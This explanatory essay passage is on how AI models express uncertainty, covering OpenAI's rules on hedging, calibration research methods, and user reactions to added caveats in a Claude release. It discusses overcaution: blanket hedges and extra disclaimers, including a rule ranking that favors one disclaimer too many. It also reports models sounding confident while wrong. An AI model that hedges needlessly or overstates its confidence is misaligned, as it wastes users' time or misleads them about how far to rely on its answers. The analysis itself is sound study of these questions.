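One of OpenAI's examples involves an MD5 hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Many websites print the hash of "hello", so a model can memorize it, and OpenAI considers it a minor fault to put "If I remember correctly" before the right answer. A model is unlikely to have memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and suggest a tool that can calculate the hash. OpenAI also rejects an answer that dismisses a question about a company's motives as "hard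 to say" when the assistant could describe existing reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic object to needless hedging for different reasons. In the 2025 text, OpenAI forbids "excessive hedging" in a passage about the length of answers, because it wastes time and users may find it condescending. Anthropic objects to understated confidence because it misrepresents what the model believes. According to Newsroom America, a later revision of OpenAI's document places truthfulness about uncertainty under honesty, which brings OpenAI's reasoning closer to Anthropic's.

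OpenAI also gives its rules different levels of authority. The rule behind the gas-leak answer has the highest level, which no instruction in a conversation can override, and the rule on professional disclaimers has a middle level. The rule against excessive hedging is a "guideline", the lowest level. When a model has to choose between one disclaimer too many and one too few, these levels favor the extra disclaimer.

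OpenAI's ranking also leaves open how often a model should hedge, because it orders the possible results without assigning them values. Suppose a confident right answer scores 10 points, a hedged right answer 8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −5 and a confident wrong answer −15. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is 13p − 5 if it hedges and 25p − 15 if it answers confidently. The model should decline to answer below about 38%, hedge between 38% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. If a confident wrong answer scores −45 instead, the model should hedge up to about 95%. The order of the five results is the same in both cases, so a developer could follow the ranking and still build a model that hedges rarely or one that hedges often.

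Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as partly a description of the company's models and partly a target for them. In tests covering all the Spec's rules, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those overall figures don't show how well either model follows the rules on hedging.

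### Matching the hedge to the model's own agreement

Developers can also train a model on examples whose hedges match its uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The researchers ask a model the same question ten times, estimate how much the other answers agree with each one, and add a stronger hedge where there is less agreement. They then train the model on the hedged answers, without needing to know which answers are true.

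For example, one of their questions asks who directed the film *Anything Else*. Suppose nine of the ten answers name Woody Allen and one names somebody else. To judge one of the nine, the researchers compare it with the other nine answers, of which eight agree and one contradicts it. That is 89% agreement. Their table assigns these phrases:

| Agreement | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Above 40%, up to 55% | Possible |
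| Above 55%, up to 70% | Likely |
| Above 70%, up to 80% | Quite likely |
| Above 80%, up to 90% | Very likely |
| Above 90% | Certain |

The answer becomes "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of *Anything Else*." The one answer that differs from the other nine gets a much weaker phrase. The researchers train the model on all ten so that it keeps giving each answer about as often as before.

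Eikema and colleagues tried this on three fairly small models. They measured how well a model's wording tracks its consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no connection. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. Asking it to express uncertainty, without training, raised the score only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two sets of questions it had not trained on. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions. The extra training took about two and a half hours on one powerful chip, after 15 hours spent preparing the examples.

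The trained model's wording can still be awkward. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered that "it is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". The model had suggested Elsley itself, and a person would more naturally offer the name as a guess. The scale also overstates confidence at the top, where ten matching answers are expressed as "certain".

A more serious limit is that a model's samples can agree and still be wrong. If nine of its ten answers repeat a common mistake, the training will teach it to call that mistake "very likely", and the user will be more confident in it than if the model had written "possibly". The method can make a model's statements match its beliefs, but it doesn't bring those beliefs closer to the evidence.

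### Correcting the wording against the facts

To deal with that gap, a developer needs a record of which answers were right. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use one to rewrite answers after the model has produced them. They begin by estimating how confident an answer sounds, as a probability m. They then calculate a corrected probability m′ from

ln(m′/(1 − m′)) = w ln(m/(1 − m)) + b,

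choosing w and b to fit the record. When b is zero, this is the recalibration formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to Canadian intelligence forecasts, with w in place of *a*. If w is 0.5, for instance, an answer that sounds 90% sure should sound 75% sure.

The system then looks up hedges that readers should take to mean about 75%, and another language model rewrites the answer with them. "It is definitely Lima" might become "It is probably Lima." The lookup also accounts for how much readers are likely to disagree about what a phrase means, since two phrases with the same average interpretation can differ greatly in how easily they are misread.

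Across five open models and three sets of questions, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58% and improved faithfulness by up to 66%. Both figures are best cases, for questions like those used to fit the correction. Yeh and colleagues call an answer more faithful if a reader who believed its wording would be less surprised by the truth, whereas Eikema and colleagues use the term for wording that matches how consistently the model answers. Language models judged how strong each hedge sounded, so the rewritten answers may sound stronger or weaker to human readers.

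Good calibration is also not enough here. If a model's original wording were unrelated to whether its answers were right, the best fit would set w to about zero. Every answer would then get the same hedge, which would be well calibrated because it matched the model's overall accuracy. Yeh and colleagues can avoid this by starting from a more informative signal than the wording, such as the model's internal probabilities or its agreement across samples.

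Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked people how strong hedges sound. They collected five ratings, from 0 to 100, for each of 10,000 hedged answers written by four language models. A small program trained on some of these ratings could score new sentences with a typical error of about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. To remove careless ratings, however, the researchers discarded every rating that was far from the average for its level of confidence, and kept only about a quarter of them. Some of the discarded ratings may have come from careful people who read the phrase differently, so the final scores probably make readers seem more alike than they are.

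Tao and colleagues used this program to test the effect of prompting a model to hedge when it is unsure. On a set of hard factual questions, the average gap between how confident GPT-5 mini sounded and how often it was right fell from 48 percentage points to 34. Its wording also separated right from wrong answers somewhat better, as the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.81. On an easier set, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.60, while asking the model for a numerical confidence gave 0.74. Prompting is therefore an easy improvement, but a large gap remains. They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on their hedged sentences, and on several sets of questions it improved in both calibration and how well its wording separated right from wrong answers.

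A simple alternative to hedging is to state confidence as a percentage, but OpenAI's rules discourage its models from doing this unless someone asks, and favor phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". This makes conversation more natural, but readers disagree about what these phrases mean, and a user deciding whether to rely on an answer may need to know whether "I think" means 55% or 85%.

### Annoyed users and trusting users

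When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it described the model as more likely to flag uncertainty about its work and less likely to make unsupported claims. Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade* reported that some users disliked the change. One complained on Reddit that every response now came with "a little asterisk" and added, "I miss when it was just wrong sometimes and didn't tell me about it." Others praised the model, and one wrote that "we should always be heading towards maximal truth".

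A few Reddit posts can't show what most users think or whether the warnings were justified. But the complaint that *every* response carried a warning deserves attention, because that would be a blanket hedge. Anthropic could check whether the warnings were informative by comparing how often flagged and unflagged claims turn out to be wrong. If the rates were similar, the critics would be right that the warnings were wasting their time.

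Research on reliance suggests caution in removing hedges. Rathi and colleagues gave bilingual volunteers difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and showed them only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". The volunteers chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. People rely less on hedged answers, and earlier work by Zhou and others found that they rely on plain answers even more than on answers with phrases like "I'm certain". Deleting "I think" from a doubtful answer therefore puts it in the form that people trust most.

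That trust is often misplaced. When the researchers had GPT-4o say how confident it was in each answer, about 15% of its most strongly worded answers were wrong. For the two Llama models they tested, the figures were 39% and 49%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Hedges can also become less effective when they are overused. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers themselves do, but volunteers were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. This suggests that people discount hedges they expect to see everywhere, although comparing languages doesn't directly test what happens when one assistant hedges more.

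Misplaced trust in plain answers and complaints about hedges call for different changes, and a developer can make both. An assistant might answer 100 questions, getting 76 right out of 80 on subjects it knows well and 10 right out of 20 on subjects it is unsure about. If it hedges every answer and the user has learned to ignore hedges, he accepts 14 mistakes. If the developer responds to complaints by deleting every hedge, he still accepts 14. If the developer deletes only the hedges on the 80 answers about familiar subjects, and the user looks up the other 20, he accepts only 4.

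Gizmodo expects developers to let users choose the tone they prefer. A setting for fewer caveats would be harmless if it removed only repeated notices and reminders that the assistant is an AI. If it also removed "I think" from guesses, users who had asked only for a brisker style would get some answers that overstated the model's confidence, and they could not tell which ones.
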